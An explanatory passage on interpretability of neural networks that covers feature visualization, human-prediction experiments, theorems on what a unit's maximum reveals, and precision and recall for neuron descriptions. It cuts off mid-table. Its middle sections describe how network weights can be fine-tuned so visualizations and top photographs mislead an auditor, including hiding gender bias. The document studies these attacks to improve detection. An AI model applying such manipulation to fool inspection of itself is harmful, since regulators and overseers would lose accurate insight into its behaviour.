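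The "not significantly better" result is still consistent with a small benefit. The reported comparisons imply that the 2017 images raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30 per cent, an estimate roughly two standard errors above zero before correction for multiple comparisons. If people without images were right 60 per cent of the time, as in 2021, the images would raise that to 66 per cent. The two studies may therefore have found about the same small benefit.

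MACO's larger benefit was measured only on units in the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class such as broccoli, hot dog or peacock. Someone who recognizes broccoli in the synthetic image only has to find the broccoli in the photograph. Units inside a network often respond to things that have no name, so a method that produces recognizable objects may help less with them.

Görgün and colleagues included inner units in the covering task they used to test VITAL, but they had no comparison group without images. On the study's four class units, people were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the synthetic method. Even on inner units, people who saw images made with the 2017 method were right 87 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent in the original study, which suggests that the trials were much easier. The pilot result was 83 per cent without any images, so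 a high score alone is weak evidence that the images helped.

In the clicking task of Colin and colleagues, people can point to any part of a photograph instead of choosing between two patches. Their clicks are still scored by the effect of hiding parts of the image, using heatmaps made by masking each part and recording how the feature's activation changes. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second heatmap method, the scores for the six networks fell by between 6 and 14 points. A click on a spot with average heatmap intensity scores at chance. A person who always clicked on the main object would probably do better than that, for the same reason that the main-object strategy worked in 2021.

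None of these later experiments tested photographs and synthetic images as separate conditions, so the finding that the two help equally with this kind of prediction is still based on 18 units in a single network.

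## Can a unit's images change while the network behaves the same?

Yes. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues changed the feature visualization of every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, and the network still classified photographs almost as well as before. The experiments on human predictions measured how much such images help people in unaltered networks. Altering a network on purpose tests instead whether a unit's behaviour on natural inputs determines its visualization.

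### Why natural inputs leave so much open

Networks are trained and usually tested on natural images, but the optimization that produces a feature visualization passes through images unlike these. Geirhos and colleagues found that a classifier could distinguish photographs from images at every stage of the optimization with 99.49 per cent accuracy. It did just as well when they switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescaling normally applied during optimization. Feature visualizations also tend to activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does.

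Hardly any photographs resemble the images that the search passes through, so a unit's activations on those images barely affect the network's accuracy, and training does little to shape them directly. The same weights also produce the unit's activations on photographs, so in an ordinary network the two sets of activations are probably related, but nothing enforces this.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives a similar warning about a model that predicts brain responses. Gradient ascent finds patterns more extreme than any in the natural distribution, so it is risky to infer from them what a brain region encodes. Still, for a region known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like images. A model's behaviour on inputs far from natural ones can therefore resemble its behaviour on natural inputs, though it doesn't have to.

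### Two units that no photograph can tell apart

Suppose that every possible input is a number between 0 and 1, and that natural inputs lie only between 0 and 0.6. One unit outputs its input unchanged, f(x) = x. A second unit, g, does the same up to 0.6 but then rises to a peak at 0.8 and falls again:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le 0.6 \\ 1 - 2\,|x - 0.8| & \text{if } x > 0.6 \end{cases}$$

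| Input | Natural? | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | no | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | no | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A search over natural inputs returns the input 0.6 for both units. A search over all inputs returns 1 for f and 0.8 for g. Repeating the search from other starting points doesn't help, because every run on g ends at 0.8. Comparing the units' peak activations doesn't help either, because both are 1.

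Replacing f with g inside a larger network would not change the output for any natural input, or the result of any experiment that used only natural inputs. But it would move the synthetic input from 1 to 0.8. Both searches are correct, since 1 is the strongest input for f and 0.8 is the strongest for g. The difference does not show that the two units respond to different things in the inputs the network is meant to process.

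With only one dimension, the second unit can differ from the first only beyond 0.6. An image has many thousands of dimensions, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so two units can match on photographs and differ elsewhere in far more ways.

### What happened in two real networks

Each unit in the last layer of Inception V1 stands for a class, such as "feather", so it is clear what the unit should respond to. Geirhos and colleagues could give each unit the visualization of another class, or make the visualizations show arbitrary pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*. When they changed every visualization in the layer, top-1 accuracy (the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is correct) fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, which is about 200 more mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Top-5 accuracy (the share for which the correct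 class is among the network's first five choices) fell from 88.858 to 88.330 per cent.

In the other network, a ResNet-50, the manipulation gave all 512 units in one intermediate layer nearly identical visualizations and left top-1 and top-5 accuracy unchanged.

An altered network could keep the same accuracy while giving different answers, if it got some photographs newly right and as many others newly wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also counted how often the original and altered networks gave the same answer. On 10,000 new photographs of the ImageNet classes, the two versions of ResNet-50 agreed every time, and the two versions of Inception V1 agreed on 9,952. The versions also almost always agreed on images unlike those used in training. On 5,878 photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class, the ResNet-50 versions agreed every time and the Inception V1 versions agreed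 on 98.6 per cent.

A further experiment supports the explanation that the altered behaviour lies where photographs don't reach. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, photographs and visualizations are closer in how strongly they activate units, and some units respond more strongly to a photograph than to the visualization. Geirhos and colleagues could still make a layer's visualizations nearly identical, but this time accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent. Because the gap between the two kinds of image was smaller, changing the network's response to visualizations also affected its response to photographs.

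Nobody could use 512 nearly identical images to predict how the 512 units differ. But in the unaltered Inception V1, participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did much better than chance with feature visualizations. So visualizations of ordinary networks usually carry some information about responses to photographs. The altered networks show that this depends on how a network happened to turn out, so it needs checking for each new one.

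### What has to stay the same?

Two later findings come from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network a little further. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, found that a unit's top-activating photographs can also change completely with little loss of accuracy. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, found that a feature visualization can change even when the network's architecture stays the same.

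"The same behaviour" can mean at least three things, so it is too imprecise to say of all these cases that the images changed and the network didn't.

Behaving the same can mean having the same *accuracy*. This is the easiest sense to measure and the weakest, because it doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes similarity of outputs from similarity of internal activations, and points out that similar outputs can come from quite different activations.

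"Behaves the same" can mean that the unit's response to every natural input x is unchanged, so f′(x) = f(x), where f and f′ are the unit's responses before and after the change. Geirhos and colleagues use this meaning when they call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's images without changing its behaviour on relevant test data.

It can also mean that the *whole layer's representation* is the same, so every unit in the layer responds to natural inputs as it did before. If the later layers are also unchanged, the network's outputs on natural inputs must stay the same too.

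Unchanged accuracy does not show that a neuron still responds to the same things. For example, a layer might have one neuron that responds to dogs and another that responds to cars. Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so no accuracy test could detect the swap. But the first neuron's images correctly change from dogs to cars, because that neuron now responds to cars.

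Scores that summarize a whole layer can miss this exchange. Klabunde and colleagues explain that most measures of representational similarity ignore the order of the neurons, and many also ignore rotations of the layer's coordinates. Such a measure would rate the two versions of the layer as identical. To find out whether a particular unit has changed, researchers have to compare that unit before and after the exchange.

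### Sorting the demonstrations

| Study and network | Images that changed | Top-1 accuracy | Units' response to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't trust your eyes*, Inception V1 | synthetic, whole last layer | 69.1% to 68.7% | almost the same |
| *Don't trust your eyes*, ResNet-50 | synthetic, 512 units | unchanged | the same |
| Bareeva and colleagues, ResNet-50 | synthetic, one unit | 76.1% to 75.1% | mostly the same |
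| Nanfack and colleagues, AlexNet | natural, whole last convolutional layer | 56.5% to 56.2% | clearly different |

The altered ResNet-50 of Geirhos and colleagues behaves the same in all three senses. Its units perform the same computations on photographs as before, and the validation loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers, did not change. Inception V1 comes close. The units in its last layer are the class scores themselves, so the 99.5 per cent agreement in predictions on new photographs is fairly direct evidence that they respond much as before. In both networks, the new visualizations would give a wrong description of how the units respond to photographs.

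Bareeva and colleagues changed the visualization of a "wolf spider" unit so that it showed features of a Dalmatian. The unit still detected wolf spiders. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a wolf spider activates it more than a randomly chosen photograph of something else, was 1.00 before and after the change.

That measure can't show whether the unit still ranks all other photographs as it did before, and here the ranking changed somewhat. Bareeva and colleagues report an overlap equivalent to about 72 shared photographs between the old and new top 100, and a Dalmatian ranked first on the new list. In a second network, which detects weapons, the visualization of an "assault rifle" unit changed to show a penguin, while about 91 of the top 100 photographs stayed the same. Both units' responses to natural inputs therefore stayed mostly, but not exactly, the same.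 Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on the network's internal representations needs a fuller analysis, so whether the network behaves the same in the third meaning remains open.

Replacing a unit's top photographs from a fixed probe dataset, as Nanfack and colleagues did, requires changing the unit itself. If every photograph activated the unit as much as before, the list would stay the same, so a new list means that at least the ranking of the unit's strongest inputs has changed. A complete mismatch between images and behaviour, like the one found in ResNet-50, is possible only for synthetic images.

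How much the units changed is a matter of measurement. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a large set of photographs by activation before and after, and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Fine-tuning with no attempt to change the images gave an average correlation of 0.97, so fewer than 2 per cent of pairs swapped order. When the top photographs of every unit in the layer changed, the average was 0.53, and nearly a quarter of pairs swapped order. For one unit, whose top five photographs went from mostly terriers to mostly barrels, the correlation was only 0.07. The old description of that unit would now be false, and the new photographs are a better guide to what it responds to.

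Nanfack and colleagues also checked whether the units had merely swapped roles, as in the example of dogs and cars. They found little sign of this. Few of the altered units were more similar to another unit's old behaviour than the original units had been to one another.

Other units fall in between. In a different version of the experiment, photographs of goldfish moved to the top for many units in the layer, yet the average correlation was 0.65, so about five in six pairs of images kept their order. Calling such a unit a goldfish detector would be right about what activates it most but mostly wrong about the rest of its range of activations. The top ten images come from more than a million training photographs, so all ten can change while the unit's responses to most images change much less.

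### Who could do this, and would anyone notice?

All of these demonstrations require someone to alter the model's weights or structure. Geirhos and colleagues write that the scenario "may rarely be plausible" and offer it mainly as a proof of concept. Researchers who study a network they trained themselves have little reason to fear deliberate deception, but they should worry that training might produce a similar mismatch by accident. The same paper therefore adds a test on unmodified networks and theorems about what a maximum can reveal.

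Manipulated images are a particular concern for an outside auditor, such as a regulator, because the developer who supplies the model has the access needed to manipulate them and may also have a motive. Nanfack and colleagues altered AlexNet so that the top-activating photographs for units related to people looked more balanced between men and women, while the network's measured gender bias in recognizing baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers stayed nearly the same. An auditor who looked only at the photographs would have thought the network fairer than it was.

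An auditor may be able to detect some manipulations. Geirhos and colleagues add components to the networks they alter. Bareeva and colleagues argue that these additions would stand out in a standard architecture, but their own result shows that an unchanged architecture does not rule out manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues expect that any one trick will be easy to detect once people know about it, and that new tricks will then follow, as has happened with adversarial examples.

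A more general safeguard is to compare a unit's top-activating photographs with its feature visualization, which Bareeva and colleagues recommend as a way to detect manipulation. After their changes, the visualization showed a Dalmatian, but the top nine photographs were still largely what one would expect of a wolf-spider unit. In the goldfish experiment, most of one unit's top photographs showed goldfish, but its visualization still suggested cats.

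Disagreement of this kind is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found it in an ordinary network, in the unit whose photographs suggested baseballs and whose optimized image suggested stripes. The comparison also depends on the probe dataset, because an auditor whose photographs include no rifles can't learn from them that a unit detects rifles.

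Agreement between top-activating examples and feature visualizations does not prove that they describe a unit accurately. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed both together while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In one layer of AlexNet, the average rank correlation between the units' responses to photographs before and after the manipulation was −0.28, so the units had changed and the new images may well have described them accurately. In the next layer it was 0.75, so the units still ranked about seven in eight pairs of photographs in their old order, although both kinds of image had changed completely.

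## How much does a unit's maximum reveal about its other responses?

A unit's maximum alone reveals very little about its other responses. Two units can have the same strongest input, and the same activation on it, yet respond differently to nearly everything else. The altered networks mostly had the reverse problem, with a unit's feature visualizations changing while its responses to photographs stayed the same.

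*Don't trust your eyes* runs these two problems together in its definition of unreliability. Its wording is about changed images with unchanged behaviour, but its formula, in which m(u) is the visualization of unit u, is

$$\exists\, u, v: \quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and } \ u \text{ and } v \text{ behave differently.}$$

This describes two units with the same image and different behaviour, like those in the altered ResNet-50.

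### Predicting a response from the two extremes

The theory in *Don't trust your eyes* models a unit as a function f that takes an input with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect search, so the reader receives the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, along with those two activations, f_min and f_max. The reader must use these to predict f(x) for any other input x. They may use any rule, and the rule's error is the largest difference between its prediction and f(x) over all inputs.

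One rule is to ignore both images and always guess the midpoint of the range. Every activation lies between f_min and f_max, so

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min}+f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This is Proposition 1: the midpoint guess never misses by more than half the range.

Theorem 1 shows that no rule based on the two images can guarantee an error below half the unit's range. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule misses by at least that much somewhere. This holds even if the reader knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces), or is monotonic (only rises, or only falls, as the input grows). A second theorem shows that no rule can guarantee the right answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

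A small example shows why. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and two units both rise from 0 to 1. The early unit does nearly all its climbing before 0.05, and the late unit does nearly all of it after 0.95:

$$f_{\text{early}}(x) = \begin{cases} 19.6\,x & \text{if } x \le 0.05 \\ 0.98 + 0.02\,\dfrac{x-0.05}{0.95} & \text{if } x > 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad f_{\text{late}}(x) = 1 - f_{\text{early}}(1-x)$$

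| Input | Early unit | Late unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have the same minimum activation at input 0 and the same maximum at input 1. At input 0.5, their activations differ by 0.979, almost the whole range. A reader who sees only the extremes must make the same guess for both units at 0.5, so the guess will be off by at least 0.489 for one or both of them. Geirhos and colleagues' proof uses a similar pair with completely flat stretches, where the gap is the full range.

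The early unit's activation is above 0.5 for 97 per cent of evenly spread inputs and the late unit's for less than 3 per cent, but a feature visualization would be the same for both.

### Which functions escape?

A reader can do better than the midpoint by already knowing enough about the unit.

| What the reader knows about the unit | What the extremes then guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is constant | exact prediction |
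| It is a straight line in one input | exact prediction |
| Its slope never exceeds a known, small limit | better prediction than the midpoint |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | an error of at least a quarter of the range can remain |
| It is linear in several inputs | exact prediction in some cases, nothing better than the midpoint in others |
| It is monotonic, piecewise affine or any neural network | nothing better than the midpoint |

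The slope limit is the most relevant to real networks. If the slope in the one-number example could never exceed 1, the activation could only rise from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so every prediction would be exact. With a limit of 1.2, the activation at 0.5 would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2, it could again be anything from 0 to 1. Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have gentler slopes, which may partly explain why people learned more from their visualizations in the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues.

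When each pixel has its own limit, the strongest image for a linear function shows whether each pixel raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much. For example, if pixels x₁ and x₂ can each range from 0 to 1, the functions 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂) are both highest when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and lowest when the values are swapped. But when both pixels are 1, the first function gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01. If the search limits the image's overall intensity instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the strongest image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, so it also shows the relative sizes of the pixels' effects.

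### Are the theorems too pessimistic?

These worst-case results measure error at the single input, and for the unit, where it is largest. In the example, the error is also large on average. The early and late units differ by 0.93 on average over evenly spread inputs, so any rule based only on the extremes must have an average error of at least 0.46 for one of them.

A more serious objection concerns the worst-case unit. Training doesn't pick functions at random, so it may not produce such a unit. *Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges this and argues that its counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them.

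Experiments with people give a partial answer. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance with synthetic references when the queries were extreme. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a reader who beats chance on one unit must do worse than chance on some other possible unit. That is true across all possible units, but the other unit may not exist in any trained network, in which case it doesn't lower the reader's accuracy in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost to chance with less extreme queries, which is better evidence that the theorems matter in practice.

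If simpler functions are easier to predict from their maximum, people should find more linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. They started an optimization from each unit's top photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. A linear unit's gradient wouldn't change direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.001). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary. The correlation was strong only for short stretches at the start of the path, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

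People also usually see several images that strongly activate a unit. The extra images give a better picture of the top of the unit's activation range but don't show how it responds over the rest of that range. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently, even close to those peaks.

### Does a network process a visualization like a photograph?

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They visualized units in the output layer, where each unit's class is known, making ten visualizations for each of ten classes chosen at random from the 1,000. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly.

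They then passed the images through the network and computed rank correlations between the activations that two images produced in the same layer. Two comparisons between photographs serve as reference points. Write s_same for the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_vis for visualizations and photographs of the same class. The normalized score is

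$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that visualizations of cats resemble photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that the visualizations resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. The score is normalized because raw correlations vary from layer to layer, and even unrelated photographs are somewhat similar. For example, if s_same were 0.30 and s_diff 0.20, an s_vis of 0.22 would give a score of only 0.2, even though the three raw values are fairly close. When s_same and s_diff are very close, small fluctuations change the score a lot, so Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where they differed by less than 0.01.

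The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers don't matter much, because a good visualization could have unusual colours or fine texture. Low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described units there as responding to parts of objects, and a picture of a cat ought to contain such parts.

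Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualizations scored badly merely because they are unlike the training images. They replaced the reference photographs with ones from two other datasets, including one whose objects belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs from these datasets still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, though visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than either dataset is.

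*Don't trust your eyes* slightly overstates its case when it concludes that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". A visualization is supposed to leave out things that merely accompany what the unit responds to, such as the sky behind an aeroplane, but photographs of the same class resemble one another partly because they share such things. A visualization may also lack properties common to all photographs, which would lower its similarity to any of them and could hide a real resemblance to its own class. These differences could explain a similarity score somewhat below 1, but scores near 0 across many layers are harder to explain and undermine the assumption that the visualization shows what the network detects in a photograph.

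Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because an image that activates mostly different units can't show the route by which photographs activate the class unit. But an image can follow that route and still mislead. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. A unit's top photographs pass automatically because they are photographs, but they can also suggest the wrong description.

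### Synthetic images that stay close to photographs

If ordinary optimization wanders too far from photographs, one remedy is to start from a photograph and stay near it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda \,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert,$$

where x₀ is the photograph, h gives the activations in an earlier layer, and λ sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from the photograph. On a version of the layer test, these images resembled photographs of their class even more than the photographs resembled one another.

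This result is plausible because each photograph combines what its class has in common with details of its own. If two photographs correlate at 0.25 because of the common part alone, an image containing only that part would correlate with each of them at √0.25, or 0.5. The penalty also pulls the activations towards those of a real photograph, so some of the method's success follows from its design.

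The images can also mislead in a new way. When the method exaggerates "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, school bus features appear even though the original photograph strongly inhibited that unit. A viewer could easily think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* recommends adding a map of the regions that affect the unit, and warns that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

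VITAL, the 2025 method based on real reference images, also brings the network's response closer to normal. Görgün and colleagues had ResNet-50 classify its own class visualizations. It gave the intended class for 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images, but for only 21 per cent of those made with the 2017 method and 29 per cent of MACO's. With those two methods, an image optimized for one class often scored higher for another. Correct classification is weak evidence that the middle layers respond normally, though, since ResNet-50 also gave the intended class for 100 per cent of DeepInversion's images, which are less recognizable.

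Other methods use an image generator to make the image realistic, but then the image may not activate the unit. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce strongly activating images. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on one sparse-autoencoder feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15, perhaps because no short phrase describes what that feature responds to. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside diffusion models, starting from an image generated with the feature's activation raised. That starting image is already close to plausible, so the result may reflect it as well as the feature.

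*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* optimizes images without a generator so that a generator can't influence the result. But the optimized image raised the predicted response of the brain's face region to 0.34, about four times the 0.08 predicted for a photograph of a face.

### From one image to a distribution

Zhou and colleagues' May 2026 method looks for the distribution of images closest to the distribution of natural images, p, among those whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is the formula given earlier, q(x) ∝ p(x)e^{βf(x)}, where a larger β gives more weight to images with high activation.

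In principle, this solves the problem of equal maxima. Someone who knew both p and q exactly could recover the unit's response to every possible natural input, up to a constant:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

If natural inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 5, about 60 per cent of the late unit's samples lie above 0.95, compared with about 5 per cent of the early unit's. The two units have the same strongest inputs, but a few dozen samples would easily be enough to distinguish them.

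In practice, people see a few samples per feature, such as the four in Zhou and colleagues' rating study. Zhou and colleagues also tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the feature's four strongest photographs, so the images in their main comparison still come from the top of the activation range. The sampler is approximate because the exact correction at each step is too hard to compute. The results also depend on the generator used to approximate p. When Zhou and colleagues used one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

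The method also can't separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. The formula changes how often each level of activation appears, but it keeps the natural proportions among images with the same activation. If birds usually sit on branches in natural images, they will usually do so in the samples too. The 2017 method was meant to avoid this confusion, so making synthetic images more natural defeats part of their original purpose.

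### The top ten photographs are also one end of a distribution

The problem of equal maxima remains when photographs replace synthetic images. The early and late units both rise throughout, so they rank any set of inputs in the same order. They will therefore have the same ten top-activating examples in any probe dataset, although one is almost always active and the other almost never is. With the illusion in BERT, by contrast, searching a second dataset could reveal the mistake.

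Printing the activations beside the examples helps a little. In a dataset of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, the late unit's activation falls from 1 to 0.82 over its top ten, while the early unit's barely changes. A reader might guess from this that the late unit is more selective, but the top ten don't show how either unit responds to the other 990 inputs. A top-nine list covers less than 0.02 per cent of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

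Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing levels of activation for a feature in the image network DINOv3. At the lower levels, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no visible ball. At the highest levels, they consistently showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably call this a tennis-ball feature and expect it not to respond to an empty court. This is a single feature, and the generator may have influenced the images. Testing the feature on photographs of courts with and without balls would be an easy way to check.

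## How can a description be tested on inputs it was not drawn from?

If a feature responds to tennis balls, it should also fire on photographs of tennis balls away from a court, such as in grass or in a shop window. Researchers can test a description by making predictions like this and checking them on inputs that were not used to write it.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single units too often skips this step, partly because a striking picture gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. They call for falsifiable claims and give examples ranging from very weak to strong. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is very weak because nobody can say what would make it false. The claim that such neurons exist is falsifiable, but finding a few tells us little about the network. By the same standard, "some image of a curve strongly activates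 this unit" is falsifiable but weak, while "this unit fires on curves and on little else" is stronger because many more results could refute it.

Testing even the bolder claim requires deciding in advance what counts as firing and what counts as a curve. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. If researchers settle such questions after seeing the activations, they can make almost any description seem to fit.

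### Recall and precision

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of the 10,000 sentences in a corpus. The 20 sentences that activate it most are all about songs, so a researcher describes the unit as "sentences about songs". Someone then reads the whole corpus and counts the sentences about songs.

| | About a song | Not about a song | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Unit does not fire | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
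| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{30}{100} = 0.30, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{30}{50} = 0.60.$$

The description fits the top 20 perfectly, but it misses 70 per cent of the sentences that activate the unit, and the unit ignores 40 per cent of the sentences about songs. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the unit as a detector and the description as the truth.)

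You need both precision and recall to detect a bad description. For this unit, "a sentence in English" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.01, while a description that fits only the top 20 has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.20. A blog post by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the more realistic example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad and has low precision, whereas "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and has low recall.

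### Where to find new inputs

The easiest test uses fresh data from the same source, such as another 10,000 sentences from the same corpus. This catches descriptions that fit only a coincidence in the 20 sentences the researcher read. It works only if the two sets are separate, and sometimes they aren't. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a popular tool, EleutherAI's delphi, drew both sets with the same random seed, so the model that wrote each description had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples. The test set also needs to be large enough, because with only 50 sentences about songs, a precision of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

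Fresh data from the same source has the same gaps, so the next step is to test the description on data from other sources. Without the song sentences, the example corpus still has 70 sentences that activate the unit, but none fits the description. Recall falls to 0 and precision is undefined (0 divided by 0), so this corpus can't be used to test whether songs activate the unit. A researcher who had started with this corpus would have seen a different top 20 and written a different description, as happened with neuron 221 in BERT.

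In the archive of a music magazine, the same description would look excellent. If a tenth of its sentences were about songs, and the unit responded to each kind of sentence at the same rate as before, recall would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.60}{0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.007} \approx 0.90,$$

where 0.007 is the share of other sentences that activate the unit. Precision would still be 0.60. So recall can triple without any change in the unit or the description, and a recall figure means little without the name of the corpus.

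Researchers can also keep the corpus and sample from the whole range of activations. Of the 80 activating sentences below the top 20, only 10 are about songs. A random sample of 20 from those 80 would include two or three about songs on average, enough to show that the description doesn't fit most of them. Weighting each part of the range by its size then gives the recall, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30. *Curve Detectors* used hand-labelled images in this way.

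Lower activations can also show what a description left out. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that activates most strongly almost only on apostrophes, but more weakly on other punctuation too. The feature also doesn't activate on many apostrophes. Two other features activate on those in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't", while this one seems to activate mainly on apostrophes before an "s". The description "apostrophes" would therefore have good recall for the strongest activations but much lower precision.

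### Writing inputs for the test

Precision is hard to measure on natural text when the described property is rare. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences from the example corpus, only about five would be about songs. Writing 50 such sentences takes much less work than finding them by random sampling.

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions of 300 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL on new text, choosing descriptions that OpenAI's automated method had scored highly. To measure precision, they had another language model write sentences containing words that fitted each description, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about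 Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday".

If a unit doesn't activate on sentences written to fit its description, the description may be wrong, or the unit may respond to only some of the inputs that seem to belong together. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two possibilities by testing features without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a sparse-autoencoder feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

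Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79 per cent of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of actual examples. Such a feature might appear to detect harmful requests but miss most of them. The true share of such features is uncertain because Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, mainly ones that were rare or that stopped firing when their examples were shortened.

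Generated text can miss cases too. EleutherAI warns that a model asked for sentences with "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". Generated text also can't measure recall, because it contains only what somebody thought to ask for. Huang and colleagues' method, which measures precision on written sentences and recall by searching a corpus, is probably the best general design.

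### Changing one property at a time

The 70 activating sentences that aren't about songs are the best clue to what the unit responds to. Suppose they all contain a film or book title in quotation marks, and the 30 activating sentences about songs all contain a song title in quotation marks. "Titles in quotation marks" would then look like a much better description than "songs". But sentences with quoted titles also tend to contain capital letters, artists' names and words like "released", and the unit could be responding to any of these.

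A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in one property. Write x for one input, x′ for the version with the property changed, and compare f(x) with f(x′). Since nothing else differs, the change must have caused any difference in activation. Here are four sentences that form minimal pairs in two directions, with invented activations:

| | With quotation marks | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The band played "Blue River" again | 4.1 | 0.3 |
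| The cinema showed "Blue River" again | 3.9 | 0.2 |

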